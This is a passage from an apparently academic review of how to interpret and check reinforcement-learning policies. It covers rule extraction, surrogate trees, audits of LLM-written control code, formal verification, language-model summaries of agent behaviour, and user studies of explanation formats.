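Two policies can also agree on most actions because those actions are routine, even if their strategies differ. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, studied programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game in which many of the actions consist of workers gathering resources. They compared each program with another chosen at random from the same set. The two took the same action in 73 per cent of states, but got the same result against only 62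 per cent of opponents.

A list of the states where the surrogate and the agent disagree would be more useful to an expert than the percentage, because the fault would appear on the list. The developer can produce this list easily, since both policies run on a computer.

### Rules learned from recorded behaviour

Inductive logic programming searches for rules that account for a set of examples. Veronese and colleagues apply it to an agent that drives a car through a simulated intersection by speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. A person first defines a vocabulary of statements about a state, for instance that a certain vehicle is crossing, is in the same lane or is closer than a given distance. Software then translates each recorded state into the statements that are true of it. For each state, the rules must imply the action the agent took and neither of the other two. The program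 ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that meets these requirements.

An invented rule in this notation would be

```
slower :- obs_is_crossing(V), obs_is_close(V, 30).
```

which means "slow down if some vehicle V is crossing and is closer than 30 units". The rule applies to whichever vehicle is crossing, so nobody has to repeat it for each one. In the rules that Veronese and colleagues obtained from their trained agent, speed depended mainly on the distance to crossing vehicles, and the car sped up only when none was in the way.

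They assess such rules by activation rate, which is the share of the times the agent took a given action in which the rules imply that action. Each action has its own rate, so an average can't hide poor results on an emergency manoeuvre that the agent seldom uses. But the rate doesn't count false alarms, where the rules imply an action the agent didn't take, and an expert would need to see those too. If the agent slowed down 100 times and the rules imply slowing in 80 of those cases, the rate is 0.8, even if the rules also imply slowing in 300 states where the agent sped up.

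The vocabulary limits which faults the rules can express. Veronese and colleagues describe traffic using only the vehicles' positions, although the agent also receives their velocities. If the agent braked too late for fast cars, no rule in that vocabulary could describe the fault.

Climent and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a policy graph, a network of simplified states connected by the actions the agent took between them. They described the pole-balancing task with ten statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left", and recorded 2,000 runs of each agent. Users can query the graph to find out what the agent will do in a certain state, when it takes a certain action, and why it did not take a different one. People could tell whether the answers made sense, but not whether they accurately described the agent.

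Climent and colleagues ran the graph as a policy, always taking the most frequent action for the current state. The pole fell or the cart left the track in a large share of runs. They observed that the agent had learned to keep the pole stable at a slant by moving the cart, which none of the ten statements could describe. After they added two more statements, the graph succeeded in 78.2 per cent of runs, compared with 78.7 per cent for the original networks.

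Two policies can succeed equally often and still behave differently. The tree in Al-Tamari and Kadour's project also kept its pole up, but with abrupt pushes that the network never made. To check for such differences, Climent and colleagues ran a mixed policy that at each step chose randomly between the network's action and the graph's. It succeeded in 73 per cent of runs, compared with 5.5 per cent when they mixed the network with random actions. This is good evidence that the two policies are compatible, but not that they agree in every situation an expert might care about.

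### Python policies for a steel mill

Language models can write readable policies without training a network. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write a policy for hot rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated steel slab to a target thickness in several passes. For each pass, the policy sets the reduction in thickness, the waiting time and the rolling speed. The language model proposed a strategy in words, wrote it as a Python function, and revised the function after receiving a detailed breakdown of its performance in eight simulated scenarios.

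The best function from 52 such searches scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written policy. But on a wider set of 81 cases, the function exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four times for the hand-written policy.

An engineer who reads Python could check much of this function against metallurgical knowledge. It waits longer between passes, up to 40 seconds, when the steel is more than 25 degrees too hot, rolls slowly when the force passes 70 per cent of a limit, and makes heavier reductions while the grains in the steel are much larger than the target size. These decisions are expressed in terms the engineer already uses, and the engineer can dispute or change the thresholds. Siboni and colleagues present this as an advantage over neural policies, but their main text reports no test with engineers.

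The function also contains a branch that never runs. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
if 0 < remaining <= allowed:
    return remaining         # finish in one pass
if remaining < allowed:
    cut = remaining / 2      # finish in two gentler passes
```

The function has already returned at the second line whenever the remaining reduction is within the allowed limit. A developer is more likely to notice this than a domain expert, as with the irrigation drain that never opens.

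Reading one function this closely is feasible, but a single search produces dozens of them, and each must handle practically endless combinations of inputs. Siboni and colleagues therefore wrote an automatic audit that checks for 11 required properties, and ran it on 174 functions at a median of 0.05 seconds each. A theorem prover established that none of the 174 ever rolls below the target thickness, exceeds the allowed reduction or requests a negative one. The audit also found that 92 of the functions never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. An engineer would want to know this, but would take a long time to establish it by reading.

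The audit software itself had faults. Before the researchers corrected it, 22 functions appeared to break rules because the software's limits on permitted actions differed from the simulator's. It also produced invalid proofs for 63 functions that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, because it treated the reduction as a constant.

Even the corrected audit missed a serious fault in the best function. While rolling a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm, the function reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm when the largest allowed reduction was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the limit, so the finishing branch did not apply. Another branch requested a reduction of 0.5 mm, but the simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 mm. The thickness stayed the same, so the function repeated the request until the episode ended.

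The function stalled in 5 of 42 scenarios outside the search range. It had passed every safety property, and a slab that stops getting thinner violates none of them. The audit would have exposed the fault if it had also required a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever that much remained and the limit allowed it, but nobody had thought to include that check.

### What a short policy costs

A shorter policy leaves less to check but may perform worse. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured how much performance is lost when a policy must be short enough to state in one spoken sentence. The data came from an experiment in which a durable goods retailer mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households from a total of 176,961. Zhang searched for the most profitable policy for deciding who should get the discount, limited to a few conditions joined by "and" and "or".

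The best sentence with three conditions selects households that spent a lot around Christmas but not in spring, or that spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It earned 23 cents (7.5 per cent) less profit per customer than the best black-box policy, but 38 cents more than mailing the discount to everybody.

Even a sentence this short can be misread. "A and not B or C" may mean "(A and not B) or C", as it does here, or "A and (not B or C)". A household that spent little both at Christmas and during the promotion gets the discount on the first reading but not on the second. A table or brackets would remove the ambiguity.

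Zhang also shows that learning the sentence directly from the data is more profitable than training a black box and then fitting a sentence to it. A surrogate uses its few conditions to imitate the black box, including distinctions that hardly affect profit, while a directly trained policy can use all of its conditions to increase profit. This is another reason to prefer direct training when a policy has to be very short, besides the danger that a fault disappears from the surrogate.

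The 7.5 per cent figure comes from one retailer and a single decision per household, so it does not apply to a doctor's or a controller's task. In the sequential tasks that Kohler and colleagues tried, the loss in performance from using a simple policy varied widely. The best balance of reward and simplicity came from a small neural network in a moon-landing task and from a tree in the video game Pong. None of their simple policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state consists of 180 numbers.

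### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so some researchers use measurements instead of human readers. Kohler and colleagues divide simulatability into how hard it is to work out one action and how hard it is to read the whole policy. They estimate the first by the time a computer needs to compute an action and the second by the policy's size in bytes. A deep tree does well on time, because computing an action requires following only one path, but poorly on size. To make the comparison fair, they rewrite every policy as plain Python with each operation written out. Trees were faster than neural networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters.

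Neither program size nor running time measures what the policy does. In the irrigation program that waters wetter soil more, swapping the 10 and the 12 fixes the fault but doesn't change either measure. Renaming "soil" to "x" makes the program smaller but harder for a grower to read.

The LINT score of Bashir and colleagues comes closer to measuring comprehension. One copy of a language model (GPT-4 in their experiments) describes a program in plain language, without using programming jargon or going line by line. A second copy, which is not given the original, tries to rebuild the program from the description. A third checks the description for jargon. The score is how closely the best of five reconstructions matches the original program's behaviour.

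Bashir and colleagues tested the score by making programs harder to understand. For ten small C programs, the system rebuilt every clear version but none of the versions that had won a contest for unreadable code. For the game-playing policies, they inserted lines that did not change the behaviour. The table gives the share of states in which the original and the reconstruction took the same action.

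| Policies | Original | Some useless code | More useless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by a search algorithm | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

For the machine-made policies, 23 useless lines were enough to lower agreement to 0.73, the same level as for a different program picked at random, so by this measure the description had lost its value. Code that never runs, such as the gentler finish in the steel-rolling function, can therefore make a policy's description less useful.

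Bashir and colleagues warn that the score will be too high if the language model knows more about the task than the intended reader, and too low if it knows less. They still regard user studies as the gold standard. The score is also weak evidence of whether a reader could judge the policy. One language model can describe a harmful policy clearly, and another can rebuild it exactly from that description. Judging a policy requires comparing what it does with what it should do, and neither LINT nor Kohler's measures include that comparison.

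### Formal checks need someone to state the property

Formal verification checks a policy against a requirement and can cover every case in a model, whereas a reader would check only a few. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies it to the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, which has 716 patient states. The user first labels states with terms such as "severe organ failure" or "low blood pressure". COOL-MC then follows the policy from the possible starting states, records every state it can lead to, and calculates the exact probability of a specified course of events, such as surviving without entering a state of severe organ failure.

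In this simulated task, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best. Gross trained a neural policy that reached 0.8751. COOL-MC also measures how much a policy depends on each of its inputs. In 93.4 per cent of states, this policy depended most on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross concludes that the policy may simply continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and might fail where past doses and present condition are no longer correlated.

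Whether this is a fault is a medical question. Some dependence on earlier doses is normal, at least for vasopressors, which clinicians change gradually. Gross claims no expertise in medical interpretation and proposes that clinicians help define the safety requirements.

Defining the labels also requires medical judgement. In this analysis, "low blood pressure" means a value in the lowest quarter of the benchmark's range of states, whereas Jeter and colleagues used the recommended minimum of 65 mm Hg. Gross suggests asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. Someone has to think of such a question first. COOL-MC can then compute the probability exactly, but the result depends on the threshold chosen for "low".

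*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether a policy acts consistently in equivalent situations. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts rules from an agent's recorded behaviour, such as that Pac-Man avoids going north when there is a wall to the north. The user specifies how situations are related, for example that rotating the maze by 90 degrees should rotate the action too. LEGIBLE then derives the matching rules for the other directions and forces the agent to follow them. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in an equivalent one.

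Across six Pac-Man levels, 8 to 16 per cent of the rule sets exposed such a weakness, compared with at most 4 per cent of randomly generated ones. Enforcing selected useful rules raised the average score in the full-sized level with capsules from 1,591 to 2,014, while training the agent for twice as long brought no improvement.

The results were less clear in five driving tasks, where the rates were between 5 and 16 per cent. Chance alone could produce the lowest rate at a significance threshold of 0.05. In three of the five tasks, random rules exposed more weaknesses than the derived ones. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not have fitted those tasks well, or that the policies generalised properly and had faults of another kind.

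LEGIBLE counts a rule as an improvement only if it raises the reward, so it will not expose bad practice that the reward does not penalise. It also assumes that the user's relations are correct. One of the driving relations treats a change to the left lane and a change to the right lane as mirror images. That may hold in the simulator, but not on a road where the law forbids overtaking on the right. Somebody who knows traffic law could reject the relation immediately if it were written as a sentence rather than a list of feature numbers.

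## Policy summaries written by language models

Domain experts can read a sentence without first learning a notation. Older systems produced sentences by filling in fixed templates, and researchers have compared these with decision trees. A template can only express patterns that its designer foresaw. A large language model can write freely about a record of an agent's actions, so it can report a pattern nobody expected, but it can also describe a sensible policy that the agent does not follow.

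### From recorded episodes to a paragraph

SySLLM, short for "Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models", produces a global explanation. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues introduced it in *From Actions to Words* (2025), and Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title. They tested it mainly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key and unlock a door. The method has five steps:

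1. Run the trained agent for 50 episodes, which are complete attempts at the task.
2. Translate every observation and action into words. A rule-based program called a captioner describes the visible objects and their positions relative to the agent, and turns each action into a phrase such as "move forward".
3. Put the captions and rewards into a prompt, together with a description of the task and a request for a concise summary.
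4. Have a language model write ten candidate summaries.
5. Convert each candidate into a vector with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and use the vectors to choose one.

If φ(Tᵢ) is the vector for candidate Tᵢ, the centre of the ten (their centroid) and each candidate's distance from it are

c = (φ(T₁) + … + φ(T₁₀)) / 10  and  dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

SySLLM keeps the candidate that is fifth closest to the centroid. Admoni and colleagues observed that candidates near the centroid tend to make general statements and that those farther away describe particular situations in more detail, so the fifth is a compromise. But this step compares the candidates only with each other, not with the agent. If one candidate mentions a fault and the other nine don't, it will probably lie far from the centroid, and SySLLM will discard it.

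The captioner determines which features the summary can mention. If an irrigation captioner reports the forecast and the amount of water but not soil moisture, the captions contain no evidence that the policy gives more water to wetter soil. Captioning is fairly easy in a simulator, which holds the exact position of every object. In a field or a hospital ward, a domain expert has to decide what to describe.

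Fifty episodes may also be too few. A fault that occurs in one episode in a hundred has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing in the log, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61.

In Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, a log can be too long for the language model to process at once. SySLLM therefore summarises each of five episodes separately and then summarises the summaries, which can hide inconsistencies between episodes. Suppose an irrigation controller gives dry soil 10 mm of water in one episode and wetter soil 12 mm in another. If the model summarises both episodes as "it waters generously when no rain is expected", it no longer has the numbers that show the inconsistency when it writes the final summary.

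Both versions of the paper used gpt-4-turbo, which newer models have superseded. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and could read longer logs, but it still could not recover details the captioner left out or behavior the agent never showed during the recording.

### What reinforcement learning researchers confirmed

Admoni and colleagues recruited six experts to check the summaries, all graduate students with research experience in training reinforcement learning agents. They were developers, not domain experts, and the task was unlocking doors in a grid world, which has no professional standards. Their judgements can show whether a summary describes an agent's behaviour accurately, but not whether it would help a doctor or a controller judge a policy.

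For each agent, three experts watched a video of about 120 seconds and each wrote a summary, following instructions similar to the language model's prompt. The researchers then split all the summaries into individual claims. Recall is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM's summary also contains, with half a point for a partial match. If an expert makes ten claims and the summary fully matches seven and partly matches two, recall is 0.8. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the expert accepts, including those the expert had not thought of but agreed with after reading them.

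| Agents | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| Six in MiniGrid | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| All eight, including two in Crafter | 0.840 | 0.839 |

The second row gives the overall result in the 2026 version. That result is higher only because of the Crafter agents, one of which acts at random.

All three experts rejected the language model's claim that an agent tasked with crossing a grid with walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The log recorded only what the agent could see and what it did, so the model had no evidence of any checking.

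High scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The experts and the language model had similar instructions, which would make their summaries more alike. Omitting a fault too rare to appear in a two-minute video would not reduce recall, because no expert would mention it. The experts also noticed different things. SySLLM's summary of one agent covered 50 per cent of one expert's claims and 92 per cent of another's.

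A sample summary in the 2025 version contains two doubtful statements. It refers to 70 episodes, although the log held 50, and it reports no sign that the agent got stuck. In a separate test of 500 episodes, this type of agent failed to unlock the door 7 per cent of the time. At that rate, a log of 50 episodes would have only about a 3 per cent chance of containing no failures. However, the 7 per cent is an average over three training runs, so the agent in the summary may have failed less often.

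### Readers like the text but perform no better with it

Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that makes a video of important and varied moments from an agent's behaviour. They recruited 192 lay participants online. Each watched a two-minute video of an agent trying to unlock a door, then rated a text summary and a highlights video of the same agent. The text got higher ratings on all eight questions, which covered qualities such as clarity, completeness and usefulness, and 75.5 per cent of participants considered it the better guide to the agent's behaviour. The comparison may have favoured text, because participants had already seen one video of the agent and would learn less from a second.

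In a second task, participants used either a text or a video summary to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than chance, and accuracy did not differ significantly between them for any of the three agents. For one agent, text readers were significantly more confident in their answers.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, found a similar gap between opinion and performance. Their system explains plans from a conventional planning program, not a learned policy, but the study is useful because both groups of participants received explanations based on the same calculations. The 131 lay participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, with 19 possible goals that were each worth points but could not all be achieved together.

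The program had worked out every minimal conflict, a set of goals that cannot all be met although any smaller subset can. For example, cooking dinner might clash with taking the children to a match. One group chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates. The other group could type questions freely or pick suggested ones, and language models translated their questions into formal queries and the results back into ordinary language, such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

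| Measure | Conversation (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum score | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Mean number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but participants rated the conversational interface as more helpful. The conversational group also asked half as many questions as the template group, partly because one typed question could trigger several queries. Within the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but this pattern did not appear in the template group. Participants chose how many questions to ask, so the more motivated ones may have both asked more and planned better.

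Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly selected questions by hand and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summarised answers were correct. They note that domain experts, the intended users, might get different results, and suspect that experts would ask more complex questions.

### How a summary can repair a faulty policy

The irrigation policy gives wetter soil more water than dry soil when no rain is expected. A language model might still summarize the policy as "The controller adapts to the forecast and the condition of the soil, giving more water when the crop needs it." This summary describes what a competent controller would do and omits the policy's inconsistency, so a grower who reads it has no reason to ask for the table. Rewording the summary would not change the agent's behavior, because the text does not directly govern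 the agent.

A language model could also misdescribe a medical policy. In simulations of the AI Clinician's sepsis policy, about half of the surviving patients left intensive care while still on vasopressors. A language model trained on medical texts could easily write that the policy weans patients off these drugs first, because doctors do. A doctor would not notice the error, since the statement matches what doctors expect.

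An experiment by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, shows that this risk occurs in practice. Their agents, an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims, search a simulated building after a disaster. Some agents prioritize rescue and clear rubble as soon as they find it, while others explore every room first. The researchers programmed these strategies, so they knew the correct explanation of each action.

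They then chose ambiguous situations, in which both strategies lead to the same action now but different actions at the next step. GPT-4 had to explain the current action. In some trials it also received examples of states and actions from the agent's behaviour. In others it received a decision path, the sequence of tests that leads to the action in a decision tree fitted to the agent. The table shows how often its explanation identified the right strategy, with 20 cases per cell.

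| Information about the agent's behaviour | Agent rescues first | Agent explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| None | 70% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to explain ambiguous actions as attempts at rescue, apparently because the task was about rescue. Giving it examples of the agent's real behaviour did not correct this. SySLLM also relies on recorded states and actions, but supplies many more of them. A newer model might do better with either the examples or SySLLM's larger record.

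Even with the decision path, GPT-4 named the right immediate goal in only 35 per cent of ambiguous cases for the agents that explored first, though it named the right strategy in 90 per cent. The path also comes from a surrogate tree, so if the tree omits a fault in the policy, the explanation will omit it too.

Readers may not notice such errors. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 university students to predict an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with explanations based on decision paths as with no explanation, and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on recorded states and actions. These ratios suggest that the explanations based on recorded behaviour made predictions worse. Yet when participants compared the two kinds, they showed no significant preference. In interviews, some admitted that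 an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much as the other one, or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

The participants also marked anything they thought was false or illogical. Their marks were not significantly related to the false statements in the explanations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect such statements, but the study was too small to establish this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 10, which includes fairly good detection. The participants were also not domain experts. An expert might recognise more errors, but would have little chance of catching a false statement that describes good practice.

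Explanations can also lead people to unsupported beliefs about an agent. In the SySLLM study, one participant had seen the agent turn at apparently random corners and wrote that the summary "explains why". The language model had access only to the agent's behaviour, so any reason it gave was a guess. Another participant said the text revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", although the agent was a trained network and contained no such code. In *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (2026), Admoni acknowledges that the more abstract and fluent explanations become, the harder it is to tell whether they reflect the agent's behaviour.

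### Rewarding explanations that predict the action

One way to discourage such repairs is to train the language model to write explanations from which a reader could work out the agent's real decision. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning. The explaining model sees the situation and what led up to it but not the decision, so it cannot just restate it. Three other language models then read the explanation and score every possible decision. The explaining model should earn a high reward when the true decision gets a high score.

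These three models stand in for human readers and may judge differently from people. Yang and colleagues therefore do not use their scores directly. They train a further network, a rectified flow, to convert random noise into scores. If z₀ is a list of random numbers, one per possible decision, and z₁ is the list of scores from a stand-in reader, the points between them are

z_t = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀

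with t running from 0 to 1. The network v learns the direction from noise to scores by minimising the average of

‖(z₁ − z₀) − v(t, z_t)‖²

It also receives the situation and the explanation as inputs. To score a new explanation, the system starts from random noise and follows v until t reaches 1. It repeats this with different noise and uses the true decision's average score as the reward. The training examples for v include only explanations from which a stand-in reader had identified the true decision.

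Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting scores can be from those of human readers:

error ≤ ε + L·√|A|·|σ − σᵣ|

Here ε is the error in fitting the stand-in readers, |A| is the number of possible decisions, and L is a constant that is often close to 1. The developer chooses σ, the size of the starting noise, and σᵣ is the size of the stand-in readers' random errors. If σ equals σᵣ, the second term is zero. The proof assumes that these errors are normally distributed around the human scores. A shared tendency to expect sensible behaviour, like GPT-4's in the rescue task, would violate that assumption.

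To test the method, Yang and colleagues measured how often another model, GPT-4o, inferred the true decision from an explanation.

| Task | Flow rewards | Best competing method | Stand-in readers' scores used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battles in the game StarCraft II | 76.4% | 72.2% | 64.0% |
| Professional exam questions | 77.2% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Mathematical word problems | 80.4% | 76.3% | 69.4% |

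StarCraft is the only one of these tasks that involves a policy acting over time, and nearly a quarter of the StarCraft explanations still led GPT-4o to the wrong decision.

The test with people used only the mathematical problems. Each of 45 participants reviewed three samples. They identified the right answer 89.2 per cent of the time with the new explanations, compared with 63.5 per cent for the better of two competing methods. Sixty per cent rated the new explanations as the least mentally demanding, but this rating does not measure how much effort any of the explanations required. Following the solution to a word problem is also very different from judging an agent's conduct over many steps.

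This reward is useful for judging policies mainly because it penalises an explanation that implies a sensible action when the agent takes a strange one. But it scores explanations one decision at a time, so a rare fault has little effect on training. A high reward also does not show that the agent acted for the stated reasons, because a reader may infer the right action from a wrong reason.

### Checking a summary against the policy

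Developers can check a summary by turning each sentence into a test and running it on the policy. For the four-state irrigation program, this takes only a few comparisons.

| Sentence in the summary | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It waters more when rain is unlikely. | Dry soil: 10 > 2. Wetter soil: 12 > 0. | True |
| It gives drier soil more water. | Rain unlikely: 10 > 12. Rain likely: 2 > 0. | False when rain is unlikely |
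| It responds effectively to conditions. | None until someone defines "effectively" | Rewrite or delete |

Vague praise like that in the last row is common in generated summaries. For example, SySLLM's summary of one MiniGrid agent includes the claim that the agent "makes informed navigation decisions", which no one could disprove from a log.

When a neural policy has too many states to list, software can search recorded episodes and situations proposed by an expert for counterexamples to the summary. Someone still has to check the tests used in this search, especially if a language model wrote them, because the model may interpret a sentence in the summary too charitably, as it did the policy.

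Testing each sentence of a summary does not reveal what the summary omits. "It waters more when rain is unlikely" passes, but it leaves out soil. To find omissions, a developer can give the summary to a second language model and have it predict the agent's actions, much as the LINT score has a model rebuild a program from its description. The developer then lists the wrong predictions as exceptions for the expert. This works best if the second model may answer "cannot tell". Otherwise it might assume, as a grower would, that dry soil gets more water. That prediction would be correct for a sensible policy, so the omission would be exposed only if the policy were faulty.

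Admoni and colleagues propose linking each pattern in a summary to recorded behaviour, such as a sequence of actions or a critical decision, so that readers can see the evidence. But a clip that illustrates "it gives drier soil more water" is easy to find, because the statement is true whenever rain is likely. The system should therefore also show the clearest exception it can find and state how often the pattern held.

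The planning study suggests a more cautious use of language models, in which other software finds the facts and the model only puts them into words. For a learned policy, that software could search for similar states with very different actions, or for actions that soon undo each other. A domain expert would define "similar" and "soon". From the irrigation log, the search would return the two rainless cases, and the language model would only have to write that wetter soil gets 12 mm and dry soil gets 10 mm. If the model added that the controller "adapts to the soil", the expert could use the two numbers in the same sentence to contradict it.

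## Experiments comparing explanation formats with lay readers

A grower can see the fault in the irrigation policy from one sentence with the right two numbers, or from a table with its rows in a helpful order. To learn which format readers use best, researchers have to keep the policy the same and change only its presentation. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) did this with 231 online participants, most of whom had no computing experience. Participants predicted the policy's actions best from a tree but considered a simplified text more useful.

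### One driving policy in four formats

The policy controls a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant saw it in one of four formats:

- a decision tree, drawn as a diagram
- basic text, a paragraph that spells out the tree's branches
- simplified text, with plainer wording and indentation
- a program, written as if-else statements in pseudocode

All four contain the same rules, so none of them can mislead by leaving something out, as a language model's summary can.

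The policy came from *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022), for which Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues collected 200 highway policies from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers saw pictures and a description of the highway but never tried the simulation. Each filled in a tree of up to 15 boxes from a fixed list of conditions and actions, then described it in ordinary language, using 92 words on average. A neural network trained on these pairs of trees and descriptions rebuilt the exact tree from the description in 80.7 per cent of highway cases.

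To compare formats, Tambwekar and Gombolay chose a tree of the largest size in the collection. It has seven conditions and eight outcomes, and the car checks three conditions before each action.

The 2022 paper also reports the four-format experiment, with the same number of participants and identical estimates, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The earlier paper presents the basic text as a description from the collection, while the later one presents it as generated from the tree by a template. If a template wrote it, the results apply more to mechanical sentences than to prose written by a person or a language model.

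### The prediction task and its score

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. In half of the conditions the video ended at a finish line, and in the other half in a crash, although the same policy drove the car in both. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each clip they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as "move right and speed up", and rated their confidence. In the second phase they answered the same four questions while viewing an explanation. They then completed a questionnaire about usability and trust.

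The main score compares the answers before and after the explanation:

score = Σ c(after) · δ(after) − Σ c(before) · δ(before)

Each sum runs over the four questions. δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 ("not confident at all") to 1 ("extremely confident").

Suppose a participant answers one of the four questions correctly before the explanation, with a confidence of 0.6 on each. The total for that phase is 0.6 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.2. With the explanation, the participant answers three correctly, with a confidence of 0.8 on each, for a total of 3 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.6. The score is the difference, 1.6 − (−1.2) = 2.8, on a scale from −8 to 8.

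The score rewards confidence as well as accuracy. A participant who gets three questions right both times, but whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, gains 0.4 without predicting more accurately. The number of correct answers is easier to interpret. Because every participant received some explanation, the experiment can compare the formats with each other but cannot show how much any of them helped beyond a second look at the clips.

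### Better predictions from trees, better ratings for text

| Measure | Significant differences between formats |
|---|---|
| Correct answers with the explanation | Tree ahead of simplified text by 1.26 questions and of basic text by 1.14 |
| Score | Tree ahead of simplified text by 2.52, program ahead of simplified text by 1.41 |
| Perceived usefulness | Simplified text ahead of tree and program |
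| Ease of use | Tree and both texts ahead of program |
| Intention to use | Simplified text ahead of program |
| Trust | None |

A lead of more than one question in four is large, given that all participants had the same rules. One likely reason is that readers of a tree can follow a single path and ignore the rest, while readers of a paragraph have to find the sentence that applies. Tambwekar and Gombolay did not test this.

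They summarise their results as a trade-off between preference and performance, but the preference for text is narrower than that implies. Only the simplified version got significantly higher usefulness ratings than the tree, and neither text was significantly easier to use. The program clearly did worst in the ratings. One participant said it made them "second guess" their first answer, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task.

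One participant who had the tree said it drew attention to the other car that mattered most in the decision, and the closest car is indeed the most important factor in this policy. Another, who described themselves as a visual learner, ignored the simplified text and relied on the video. Across the whole sample, however, self-reported learning style made no significant difference to predictions or ratings. Seeing the crash worsened participants' attitude to the agent but did not affect their scores.

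Readers' opinions are therefore a poor guide to which format helps them predict an agent's behavior. Similarly, participants in the SySLLM study preferred text to video but did not identify agents more accurately with text.

### What computing experience changed

The effect of format depended on participants' computing experience. Simplified text's score relative to the tree's was an estimated 2.16 points higher among inexperienced participants than among experienced ones, and its score relative to the program's was an estimated 1.44 points higher.

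Each of these numbers is a difference between two differences, so it does not show which format scored higher in either group. Suppose inexperienced readers average 2.0 with the tree and 1.5 with simplified text, while experienced readers average 3.5 and 0.8. The tree's lead grows by 2.2, from 0.5 in the first group to 2.7 in the second, but the tree is ahead in both. The 2022 paper states that inexperienced participants had better scores with simplified text than with the tree. The 2024 paper, using the same estimates, more cautiously calls these "relative" scores.

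Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, which leaves 11 or 12 for each format. Participants rated their own experience, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest using a short competency quiz instead.

It is also unclear how much the inexperienced majority benefited from the tree and the program. When a regression includes a shift of this kind, its main estimate of a format's effect applies only to one baseline level of experience, and neither paper's results section states which level that is. If the baseline is the experienced group, the tree's lead of 2.52 over simplified text applies to those 46 people. For everybody else, the tree's lead would be 2.52 − 2.16 = 0.36, and the program's lead of 1.41 would disappear. If the baseline is the inexperienced group, the tree's lead for them is the full 2.52. Average scores for each format within each group would show which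 is correct.

This matters for doctors or air traffic controllers who do not program because, like the majority, they have little computing experience. The experiment is good evidence that a tree can support prediction better than a text with the same content, but weaker evidence that it does so for people with little computing experience.

### Predicting an action without judging it

A person wrote the policy in this experiment, using conditions that were already English phrases. A learned policy may be much larger and may contain numerical thresholds, or weighted sums like those in ProRL's scheduling programs. A tree diagram would not make these thresholds or sums easier to interpret.

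Participants had to predict the car's actions and were not asked to look for faults in its policy. The policy probably had at least one fault, since the car crashed in one of the opening videos. One answer option was that the car would keep its speed and crash into the car ahead. Correctly predicting a crash would earn the same credit as correctly predicting a safe lane change. Participants did not have to say which rule led to a crash, or whether the car behaved differently in similar traffic.

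The best format for predicting an agent's actions may not be the best for finding inconsistencies. A reader can predict one action by following a single path through the tree, but comparing similar cases involves at least two paths, whose ends may lie far apart, so a reader could predict both actions perfectly without ever comparing them.

### Judging whether a policy has improved

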